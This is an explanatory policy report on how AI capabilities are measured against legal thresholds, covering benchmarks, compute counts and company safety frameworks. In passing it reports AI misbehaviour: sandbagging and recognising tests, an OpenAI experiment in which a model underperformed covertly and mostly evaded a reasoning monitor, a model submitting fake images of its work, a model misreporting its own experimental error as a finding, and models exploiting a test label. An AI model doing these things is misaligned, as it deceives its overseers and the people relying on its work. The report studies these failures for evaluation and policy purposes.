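A test stops separating the best systems from one another once they solve nearly all of it. METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, but even the larger set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do (METR, 2026). By March, Cotra, who works at METR, was reporting a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was so high because the set had few very long tasks that the model could fail. If a law had set the threshold at 24 hours, the data would not have shown which side of it Opus 4.6 was on. In May, just over three months after enlarging the set, METR added a warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

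Longer tasks solve this problem for a while. At the current growth rate, a set whose hardest tasks are ten times as long as the best model's horizon will last about a year. If that horizon is 40 hours, each of those tasks takes a person 400 hours. Having four people attempt each of 50 tasks of that length would take 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work, and some attempts would fail. As models improve, testers will therefore more often estimate human time instead of measuring it, and these estimates are the weakest part of the method.

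Adding longer tasks may also change how much progress a given increase in time horizon represents. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why new tasks lasting weeks should fit the old pattern.

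If a statute names a particular set of tasks, every leading model will soon have mastered them. Officials who replace the tasks may shift the threshold without meaning to. METR acknowledged that its January task set slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. Officials could reduce this risk by running the same models on both sets and adjusting the cut-off so that the same models stay above it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that lawmakers provide for replacing the measure itself as well as updating the cut-off.

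Tests also lose value when their questions leak. Language models learn from much of the public internet, and a model that has seen the questions can score well from memory. Testers call this contamination. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes leaks more likely.

METR's note included a partial check for memorisation. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so it recalculated the horizons without them. The 50% horizon stayed about the same for most models but fell by 40% for Opus 4.6, which would reduce Cotra's figure of 12 hours to about seven. METR attributed the drop to high scores on one group of public tasks in machine-learning research, and thought the scores legitimate. The model may have been better at that kind of work, but a comparison of public and private tasks can't distinguish this from memorisation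 unless the two groups are otherwise alike.

The obvious remedy is to keep the questions private. METR, for example, uses an outside provider to run an open model only if the provider keeps no data from the test. But a defendant facing prison would want to see the questions, and courts are unlikely to convict someone based on a secret test. An official testing body could write new questions for each case and publish them afterwards, but it would have to pay for a new set each time.

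### How hard the tester tries

Elicitation can change a result as much as a new model does, as the poker experiment showed. METR therefore starts by trying each model on a small set of practice tasks. During practice, it chooses the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then measures the model on separate tasks, so that the adjustments can't be tailored to the test. It also checks whether the model had a large enough computing budget. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

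Few outsiders can judge whether a company has made a similar effort. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The developers included many of the recommended details inconsistently and left some out entirely. The study singles out elicitation as needing better documentation. Without that information, a low score could mean that the model is weak or that the testers did too little to draw out its abilities.

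A capability trigger gives the developer a reason not to try hard to improve its model's test performance. It could follow the rules of a test exactly, use the plainest instructions and get a result below the threshold, even though customers would find better instructions within weeks. A law can limit this by setting a minimum effort, such as a computing budget, a list of tools and a number of days for an independent team to improve the model's performance. The result would still be a lower bound on what the model can do, so the threshold might need to be set below the level that worries the drafters.

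A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. It might hold back, which researchers call sandbagging, or find a way to get credit without doing the task. METR looks for unearned credit with software and manual searches, and several people then review the suspicious runs. Sandbagging is harder to detect because it looks like inability. Features such as complete instructions and a clear criterion for success make a task easy to grade, but they also make it look unlike ordinary work, so a capable model can probably recognise it as a test. Testers can hide some tasks among ordinary requests and compare test results with the model's performance in real use. The test results deserve little trust if the model performs much better in real use.

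### A score of 68 and a threshold of 70

Even a sound test has a margin of error. Suppose a law applies to systems that score 70 or more out of 100. A test with about 230 independent right-or-wrong questions, roughly the size of METR's 228-task set, would have a standard error of about 3 points near that threshold.

A system with a true score of 68 lies two-thirds of a standard error below the threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve, it will score 70 or more about 25% of the time. The chance that it does so at least once in three independent tries is

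1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%.

A regulator who can repeat the test and use the highest score will therefore catch this system more often than not, although it should be exempt. A developer can do the reverse if the law accepts any score below 70 as grounds for exemption. A system with a true score of 72 should be covered, but it has the same 58% chance of scoring below 70 at least once in three tries, and about a 95% chance in ten.

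| Rule for applying the law | System at 68 is wrongly covered | System at 72 wrongly escapes |
|---|---|---|
| One test at 70 or more | 25% | 25% |
| At least one of three at 70 or more | 58% | 2% |
| All three at 70 or more | 2% | 58% |
| Average of three at 70 or more | 12% | 12% |

Averaging treats both sides equally and makes both errors rarer. The other two ways of combining three tests each heavily favour one side, and either side would have good reason to argue for the one it prefers after seeing the scores. The rules therefore have to specify the number of tries and how to combine them before anyone runs the test.

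These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but they aren't if each one uses the same questions. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same METR task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, with the chances of success that the standard curve predicts, the figure would have been about 60%. A model that can't do a particular task will mostly keep failing it, so repeating the same tasks does little to help predict how it would do on different ones.

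Suppose that 80% of the variance in the score comes from the choice of questions and stays the same from one try to the next. The chance that the system at 68 gets at least one high result in three tries then drops from 58% to about 38%. But averaging the three scores lowers the risk of wrongly covering the system only from 25% to 24%. Adding new questions until there are nine times as many, or about 2,100, would lower that risk to about 2%, because the standard error would fall to 1 point.

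Adding more questions to a test does not settle which test the law should use. If the law set a threshold of 70 on Epoch's work tasks, Fable 5.2 would be above it and GPT-6.2 Astra below it. On Epoch's general index, any threshold that clearly covered one model would probably cover the other. A developer allowed to choose from a list of approved tests would pick the one on which its own model scores lowest, and an official who wanted to stop that model would pick one on which it scores higher.

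Who bears the burden of proof can matter even more than the number of tries. Suppose the state has to show with 95% confidence that a system's true score is at least 70. On a single test with a standard error of 3, the system needs to score about 75, and one with a true score of 72 will fall short of that 84% of the time. If instead the developer has to show with the same confidence that its system is below 70, the system needs to score about 65 or lower. A system with a true score of 68, which the law is not meant to cover, will then be covered 84% of the time.

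If a system scores between 65 and 75, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. For a reporting duty, the burden can fall on the developer, because false alarms do little harm. Where the penalty is prison, it should fall on the prosecution, and criminal courts would normally insist on that. A law with both reporting duties and prison sentences could require reports from any developer whose system scores above 65, and require a second test with new questions before any more serious consequence.

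Whatever the rule, testers should register each official run in advance and report every result, including those from abandoned runs. A company could still rehearse in private, and if it knew the test well, it could stop improving the tested skills at a score of 64 while training its model on everything else.

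## Has any system crossed the line already?

By December 2026, AI had solved mathematical problems that no one who tried had been able to solve. Yet the best public models still fell short of the standard that Epoch AI, a research group, sets for its own staff. AI at this level clearly counts as AGI or superintelligence under some definitions in current use, but clearly does not under others.

### Problems that no person had solved

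On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. He had worked on the proof with internal versions of Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and no human has read all of it. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) cites Alpöge's estimate that a readable version would be more than 250,000 pages long.

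Lean's users confirmed the proof within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code successfully. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves the Riemann Hypothesis as stated in Lean's public library of mathematics, which experts had vetted. Several independent programs then checked the proof. Two of those programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

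It is harder to say how much of the work the machine did. Pagel compares such AI systems to a research team that proposes a strategy, splits the problem into smaller claims and tries to prove each one, with some agents supervising others and abandoning dead ends. A human mathematician frames the question and guides the work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that Alpöge's work with Claude took months of repeated, expert-guided attempts. The proof is therefore better evidence of what Claude can do with an expert than of what it can do alone.

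OpenAI's results of 6 October involved much less human help, since most came from a single prompt. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems that mathematicians had not solved, and published results on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research of this kind. The model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried.

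Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Each full solution took about 17 attempts, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000. Even the higher figure is less than most mathematicians earn in a year, so a cost limit in a legal definition would probably not exclude these results.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. Pagel used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems instead and counted about three solutions a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. The totals depend on the list, but 2026 stands far above earlier years on both.

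AI is good at more than finding counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single exception. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Open problems avoid some of the faults of ordinary tests. A model can't have memorised an answer that nobody had, and the human baseline is a whole profession's failure to find one. djbinder calls leading AI systems "superhuman" at solving such problems. The evidence supports that, but it covers only one skill.

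*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that solving problems in this way does not advance mathematics. According to the paper, people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and generalising its proof, and large numbers of unreadable proofs use up the limited attention this takes. That is a serious worry for mathematicians, but it matters less for a capability trigger, because a machine can break a cipher even if nobody understands how.

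### From 8% to 74% on expert questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions that specialists wrote on more than a hundred subjects. The answers are short and easy to check. The best model scored 8% in early 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools.

Some of that rise comes from the test's design. Its makers rejected questions that leading models could already answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. Testing conditions also matter a little. An earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, according to figures that Vellum, an AI software company, took from Anthropic's announcement. Its predecessor, Fable 5, scored 57.8% without tools in Anthropic's own results. Outside testers gave it 53%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, and it refused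 to answer 9% of the questions. These differences of four or five points explain little of the 66-point rise.

Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% is almost certainly higher than any one person could achieve unaided, because nobody is a specialist in a hundred subjects. But it falls short of what the experts who wrote the questions would score as a group, since each could presumably answer their own.

### Freelance projects

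The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index to measure whether AI can do paid work from start to finish. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

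In October 2025, the best system did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Fable 5 at 15.8% in mid-2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, which is 99 projects if that test used all 240. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each reached only about 21%, so the high result depends heavily on a single model.

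The increase is due to changes in the testing as well as better models. For the mid-2026 round, the testers added a second agent that inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. They also set a spending limit of $150 per project for Fable 5, compared with $50 for the other models.

People still have to grade the work, because AI graders overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold when the Center for AI Safety tried them. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its 3D model, which a grader could detect only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry. Project length, which METR uses to measure difficulty, was also a poor predictor of whether AI could do the project.

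Programming results are similar. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a change to a program is good enough for a real open-source project to accept. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) reports 49.1% for Fable 5.2 and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, although Fable ran at a higher effort setting. At its maximum effort setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and did worse than at the setting below.

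### A research group's own work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports tests of AI models on work that Epoch AI's own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. A model's score is the share of a task's listed requirements that it meets, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. The leaders in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The newer models tested in November still fell short of the staff standard on every task.

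Meeting 65% of the requirements does not mean doing 65% of the job, because the remaining requirements may be the hardest. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It reported these failures as a major finding about the models. An employee would have to notice the mistake and repeat the experiment, which could take longer than doing it properly the first time.

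Epoch's way of choosing tasks also makes it more likely that AI will fail all of them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes every task that AI masters, AI will always fail the rest. The result is good evidence that AI cannot yet replace Epoch's staff, but weaker evidence that it can do none of their work.

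Whether a system has crossed the line also depends on which humans it is compared with. Hong reports that in the November round, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but not as well as an employee. If a law compared AI with "a professional", a court would have to decide whether that meant a contractor or an employee.

### Different machines, different people

The mathematical results and the work results come partly from different models. Alpöge used internal Claude models. In September an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid motion, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports. The November figures for freelance and office work come from Fable 5.2 and other models that customers can use. The internal models may be better at office work too, in which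 case the public evidence understates how close AI is to a legal threshold. The companies could find out by running the internal models on the same tasks.

The results also differ in which people they compare AI with. The Remote Labor Index compares it with a professional in each field. If every field had the same number of projects, a person would have to work at a professional level in nine or ten of the 23 fields to match Fable 5.2's 41.3%, which very few people could do. So the same score can support both the claim that AI is more versatile than any human and the claim that it is worse than professionals at most of their work.

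### Who says AGI is here?

In a comment in *Nature* in early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current AI already has human-level general intelligence. They reasoned that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no human has either. AI has since become better at more things, which strengthens their case but doesn't show that its remaining gaps are like human ones. For example, a chemist who knows no law can learn some, whereas GPT-5 could not remember a conversation from the day before.

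Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said in March 2026 that he thought AGI had arrived. His interviewer, Lex Fridman, had asked about AI that could start and run a technology company worth a billion dollars. Huang had in mind something like a hugely popular but short-lived app, and he gave AI agents no chance of building a company like Nvidia. His claim is much weaker than it sounds, because one lucky product would meet this standard.

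On the other side, Lord Tarassenko, an engineering professor in the House of Lords, judged in January 2026 that general AI was still at the lowest level, the rating Morris and colleagues had given ChatGPT in 2023. His assessment is now out of date, because it predates the proofs of summer and autumn 2026 and a more than tenfold rise in the best score on the Remote Labor Index.

Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks in every domain, which is a more durable reason for denying that AGI is here. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised its total score. A system could therefore transform mathematics without getting any closer to AGI as they define it.

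### Facts and words

If two people accept every test result and still disagree about whether AGI is here, they disagree about what "AGI" means. Chen and colleagues don't require a system to be good at everything, so they could accept Hendrycks and colleagues' scores without changing their own conclusion. DeMillo and Lipton could accept that a proof is correct and still deny that it advances mathematics. More testing would settle neither dispute, but a legislature could settle the first for legal purposes by defining AGI.

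Other disagreements are about facts. Better tests could show whether the companies' internal models can do ordinary office work, whether newer models can retain what they learn, and how much of the Riemann proof depended on Alpöge's guidance. The answers could change some of the verdicts below, which are based on the public evidence as of early December 2026.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason | Remaining dispute |
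|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues' "Emerging" AGI: at least equal to an unskilled person | Met | The best models far surpass unskilled people at a wide range of mental tasks | Very little |
| Chen and colleagues: broad ability, with gaps allowed | Met | High scores across academic subjects, mathematics and programming | Words: how large the gaps may be |
| Morris and colleagues' "Competent" AGI: the median skilled adult at most tasks | Arguably met | Superhuman at some mathematics, but acceptable on only 41.3% of freelance projects | Both: who counts as skilled, and how AI would do on a full list of tasks |
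| Sanders–Casar summary: matches people at "a broad range" of tasks | Arguably met | Professional-level work on some projects, as well as the mathematics | Words: what counts as a broad range |
| Sanders–Casar bill in press reports: beats people at most tasks | Not met if the comparison is with professionals | Most freelance projects still fall short of professional work | Words: the reports don't specify which people |
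| S. 2938: matches people at most tasks, works alone for long periods and could escape control by changing itself | Not met | Models still do worst at open-ended work | Facts: how long internal models can work without guidance |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at "most economically valuable work" | Not met | 41.3% is less than half, and acceptable work need not be better than a person's | Mostly facts: how AI does at work outside the index |
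| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks in ten domains | Not met | GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, and success in mathematics cannot make up for that | Facts: how newer models score |
| UK draft: can seriously damage national security by disabling the authorities | Not met | Agents have broken into companies, but no public test shows that they could disable the police or the army | Facts: the strength of the attack and of Britain's defences |
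| Bostrom's superintelligence: much smarter than the best humans in practically every field | Not met | Superhuman at solving some mathematical problems, but below Epoch's staff at research and design | Very little |

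## Can computing power or narrower abilities stand in?

Lawmakers who don't want to choose between these definitions can use something easier to measure. Existing laws mostly rely on training compute and company revenue, while AI companies' safety policies rely on narrow abilities, such as skill at hacking. Neither substitute shows whether a machine is as intelligent as a person, but governments and companies have applied both.

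### Counting operations and revenue

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". Training compute is at least easy to estimate. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects it. The total is therefore roughly

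operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens needs

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

This is 20% above the 10^26 line in American laws and bills, and twelve times the EU's line of 10^25. The developer could get below 10^26 by removing slightly more than a sixth of the training text, which would hardly change what the model can do. The formula also assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token, but many large models use only some of them, and only those count. If a tenth are active, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the European line but far below the American one.

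The EU's AI Act uses computing power as a stand-in for "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) explains that systemic risk under the Act is risk specific to these capabilities that significantly affects the European market, because of a model's reach or its foreseeable effects on matters such as public health and security. The Act compares models with one another, not with people, so a model that outperformed every human could lack high-impact capabilities if newer models were far more capable.

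Crossing 10^25 operations creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. A model with systemic risk also loses the Act's exemptions for open-source models.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in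 California. A similar law in Illinois also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

Revenue measures the company rather than the model. A revenue threshold spares universities and small firms the cost of compliance, and accountants already audit revenue. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing for sale would escape the heavier duties no matter what it built.

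### Why the count drifts away from ability

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the eight-month rate continues, an ability that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to reach today will take 3 × 10^25 in 16 months, less than a third of the American threshold.

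The computing done when a model is used also matters more than it did, and a count of training computing leaves it out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, attributes the company's faster releases to reasoning advances that "can unlock new capabilities without as much training". A model that reasons can spend longer on a hard problem, and a user can set many copies to work on it together. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, the company let up to 64 sub-agents work together when it tested how well Astra could break into hardened software.

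A developer can also train a small model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. The small model's count of training operations leaves out those used to train the stronger one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for its November models.

| Hypothetical model | Operations | EU line (10^25) | US line (10^26) |
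|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| Equally able model, built 16 months later | 3 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Small copy, with 10^11 parameters and 10^13 tokens of the original's answers | 6 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Original, run as 64 cooperating agents | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

The small copy would probably do worse than the original on tasks unlike those it learned from, but might still be good at the one skill that worries a regulator. The count can also overstate a model's ability, because a company that wastes computing on a bad method can cross the threshold with a mediocre model.

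Lawmakers could move the computing threshold, but the right direction depends on what they want to cover. To keep covering a fixed level of ability, they would have to lower it as methods improve, and it would then cover more and more companies. A law against machines that match people would need this approach. To cover only the leading companies, lawmakers would have to raise the threshold as those companies use more computing power. That approach fits the AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

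### What a count can do that a test can't

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept all this and still prefer them, because a developer knows before training ends how many operations it will take. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second but averages 40% of that in practice, 30,000 such chips would need more than three months to perform 10^26 operations. A developer has to plan such a run well in advance, and a regulator could compare the developer's figures with its chip purchases and electricity bills.

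Test results come much later. OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" the highest level of hacking ability in Astra only in August 2026, when the model was already far enough along to test, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company took almost four more weeks to decide that Astra had reached that level.

The count also leaves less to argue about. A company and a regulator might disagree over whether to include abandoned training runs or the computing used to generate training data, but a rule can settle that. It is much harder to write a rule for how much effort a tester must put into bringing out a model's abilities.

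A model also can't lower the count of computing power used to train it, but it can deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all of them for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it tends to do this on its own. The result still weakens any finding that a model is below a capability threshold.

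These advantages matter less when the law imposes a ban. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, which reportedly starts at 10^25 operations, would stop the second model in the table but not the small copy, even though the copy might be better at hacking.

### Novices, experts and mid-career engineers

Company policies set thresholds for the dangerous abilities themselves. OpenAI's framework tracks three such abilities and sets two levels for each, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

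| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps "novice" actors create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
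| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a "mid-career research engineer assistant" | Is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or delivers a new generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The framework still compares models with people, but more narrowly. A tester asks whether a model helps a novice or does the work of an engineer, rather than whether it matches "humans". The framework also fixes a date for some comparisons, which general definitions seldom do. It measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and help to researchers against their output in 2024, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better AI.

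OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five conditions, including that the company can measure it and that it could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If narrow thresholds turn out to be easier to apply than general ones, this is partly because OpenAI left out abilities it could not yet measure well. An AI's abilities to work alone for long periods, copy itself and undermine safeguards are on a secondary list without thresholds, though all three matter to people who fear losing control of AI.

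Other companies compare AI with different workers. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 set one at automating, at a similar cost, the work of any team of Google researchers who improve AI. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher but not a team would meet only Anthropic's threshold.

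Few governments have written such thresholds into law. The British bill's precursor skills are similar but have no graded levels. Schwab and colleagues studied the EU and 19 countries without a leading AI developer, and found that prohibitions concerned uses of a system almost four times as often as its capabilities. Outside the EU, none of the countries legally required developers to evaluate their models.

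### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking

The cybersecurity threshold was in dispute before Astra came out. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, experts told Fortune (2026) that the company's models might already have reached the Critical level. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, as High. One critic argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

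On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model. Scores on standard tests could not have established this. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, but it may have remembered some of them. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws.

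The most direct evidence came from attacks on real products in a laboratory. Experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser and run its own commands on the computer. The experts noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also started from an ordinary user's account on a hardened operating system and gained full control within 12 hours.

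Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got a less clear-cut result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks worked against browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

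Whether Astra crossed the line therefore depends on the words "many" and "hardened". OpenAI's published account of its own attacks covers one browser and one operating system, and two products are not obviously "many" critical systems. The alternative condition, a new strategy against hardened targets, does not require "many" systems, but it leaves open how new the strategy has to be. OpenAI erred on the side of caution, which is reasonable for a company deciding how carefully to handle its own product. A prosecutor would have found it harder to prove that Astra crossed the line, because the defence could have called Irregular as a witness.

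The rating had consequences, though milder ones than the word "halt" suggests. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, encrypted copies of the model and monitored all its work with tools. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the July attack, and it held back one large run until 28 August. It then judged its new safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating. The framework allows this because the halt ends once the company has specified adequate safeguards. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide without needing outside approval, and a committee of the board oversees them.

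### Better than most virologists, but not Critical

OpenAI rated Astra High in biology based on four tests. For three, OpenAI set the standard near the 80th percentile of a group of experts. For the fourth, it used the answers that experts most often gave. Because Astra refuses many dangerous questions, OpenAI also calculated what the model's score would be if every refusal counted as a success.

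| Test | Standard | Astra's score | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% (36 experts) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab methods | 54% (19 experts) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% (most common expert answers) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab methods | 36.4% (12 experts) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, but it passed the one on hands-on knowledge only because OpenAI counted refusals as successes. Its true score is between 63.3% and 90%, and the standard lies within that range. The standard also depends on which people are sampled. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile is set by the scores of two or three of them, so one brilliant recruit could noticeably raise it.

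The definition of High concerns how much a model helps a novice in a real laboratory, so passing these tests does not prove that Astra meets it. OpenAI infers the amount of help from the model's answers and acknowledges that laboratory studies might change its conclusion. It is considering retiring two of the four tests because models now do so well on them.

The evidence about the Critical level is further removed from the danger. OpenAI used four prediction tasks, such as working out how changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra scored 0.40 on that task, below the standard of 0.60, and also fell short on the other three. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts about the standard for three of the tasks and still described setting a standard as difficult. The tasks are themselves proxies, so a model could be poor at predicting what a protein does and still be good at another step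 towards a weapon.

Earlier tests had subtler faults. OpenAI retired one in which the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins worked, without knowing how many did. Some interim versions of the model inferred that only one did from a label in the test software that included "single_true".

Anthropic also sets a lower threshold for known biological weapons and a higher threshold for new ones. It had already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold, and in November 2026 it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews such reports, agreed with the judgement but doubted that the tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

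### From research intern to research engineer

OpenAI's judgement on automated AI research changed within eleven weeks. On 3 September it rated GPT-6 Astra below High. In one test, Astra found the cause of 78% of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, but this was below the company's standard.

Three days later, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company reported its agents did three days' work for each day worked by its human researchers.

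That seems like giving every researcher three assistants, when the High threshold requires only one. Both judgements can be right if the agents' work is simpler than a mid-career engineer's, and OpenAI pointed out that people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. But the framework has no rule for converting a large amount of junior work into a smaller amount of senior work, so a different company could have looked at the same figures and declared the threshold crossed.

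On 17 November OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gave GPT-6.2 Astra a rating of High for self-improvement, the first such rating for a model that OpenAI had released to the public. GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that rating. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for admitting the result, but did not expect the extra monitoring and checks to be enough when they were most needed.

The next day, the company published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which reports its agents' use, their cost relative to human labour, the number of experiments and its researchers' views of AI. The researchers' views are relevant because the High threshold is about how much a model helps them. Those views would be weak evidence in court, since employees have a financial interest in the answer and may not notice how much time they spend correcting the agents.

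The Critical threshold for self-improvement has attracted the most detailed criticism. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that nobody has defined a "generational" improvement or "several months", and that OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached the threshold. In the report on the earlier GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked ability that no outsider had evaluated. The post also points out that Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress, whereas OpenAI's is a fivefold increase.

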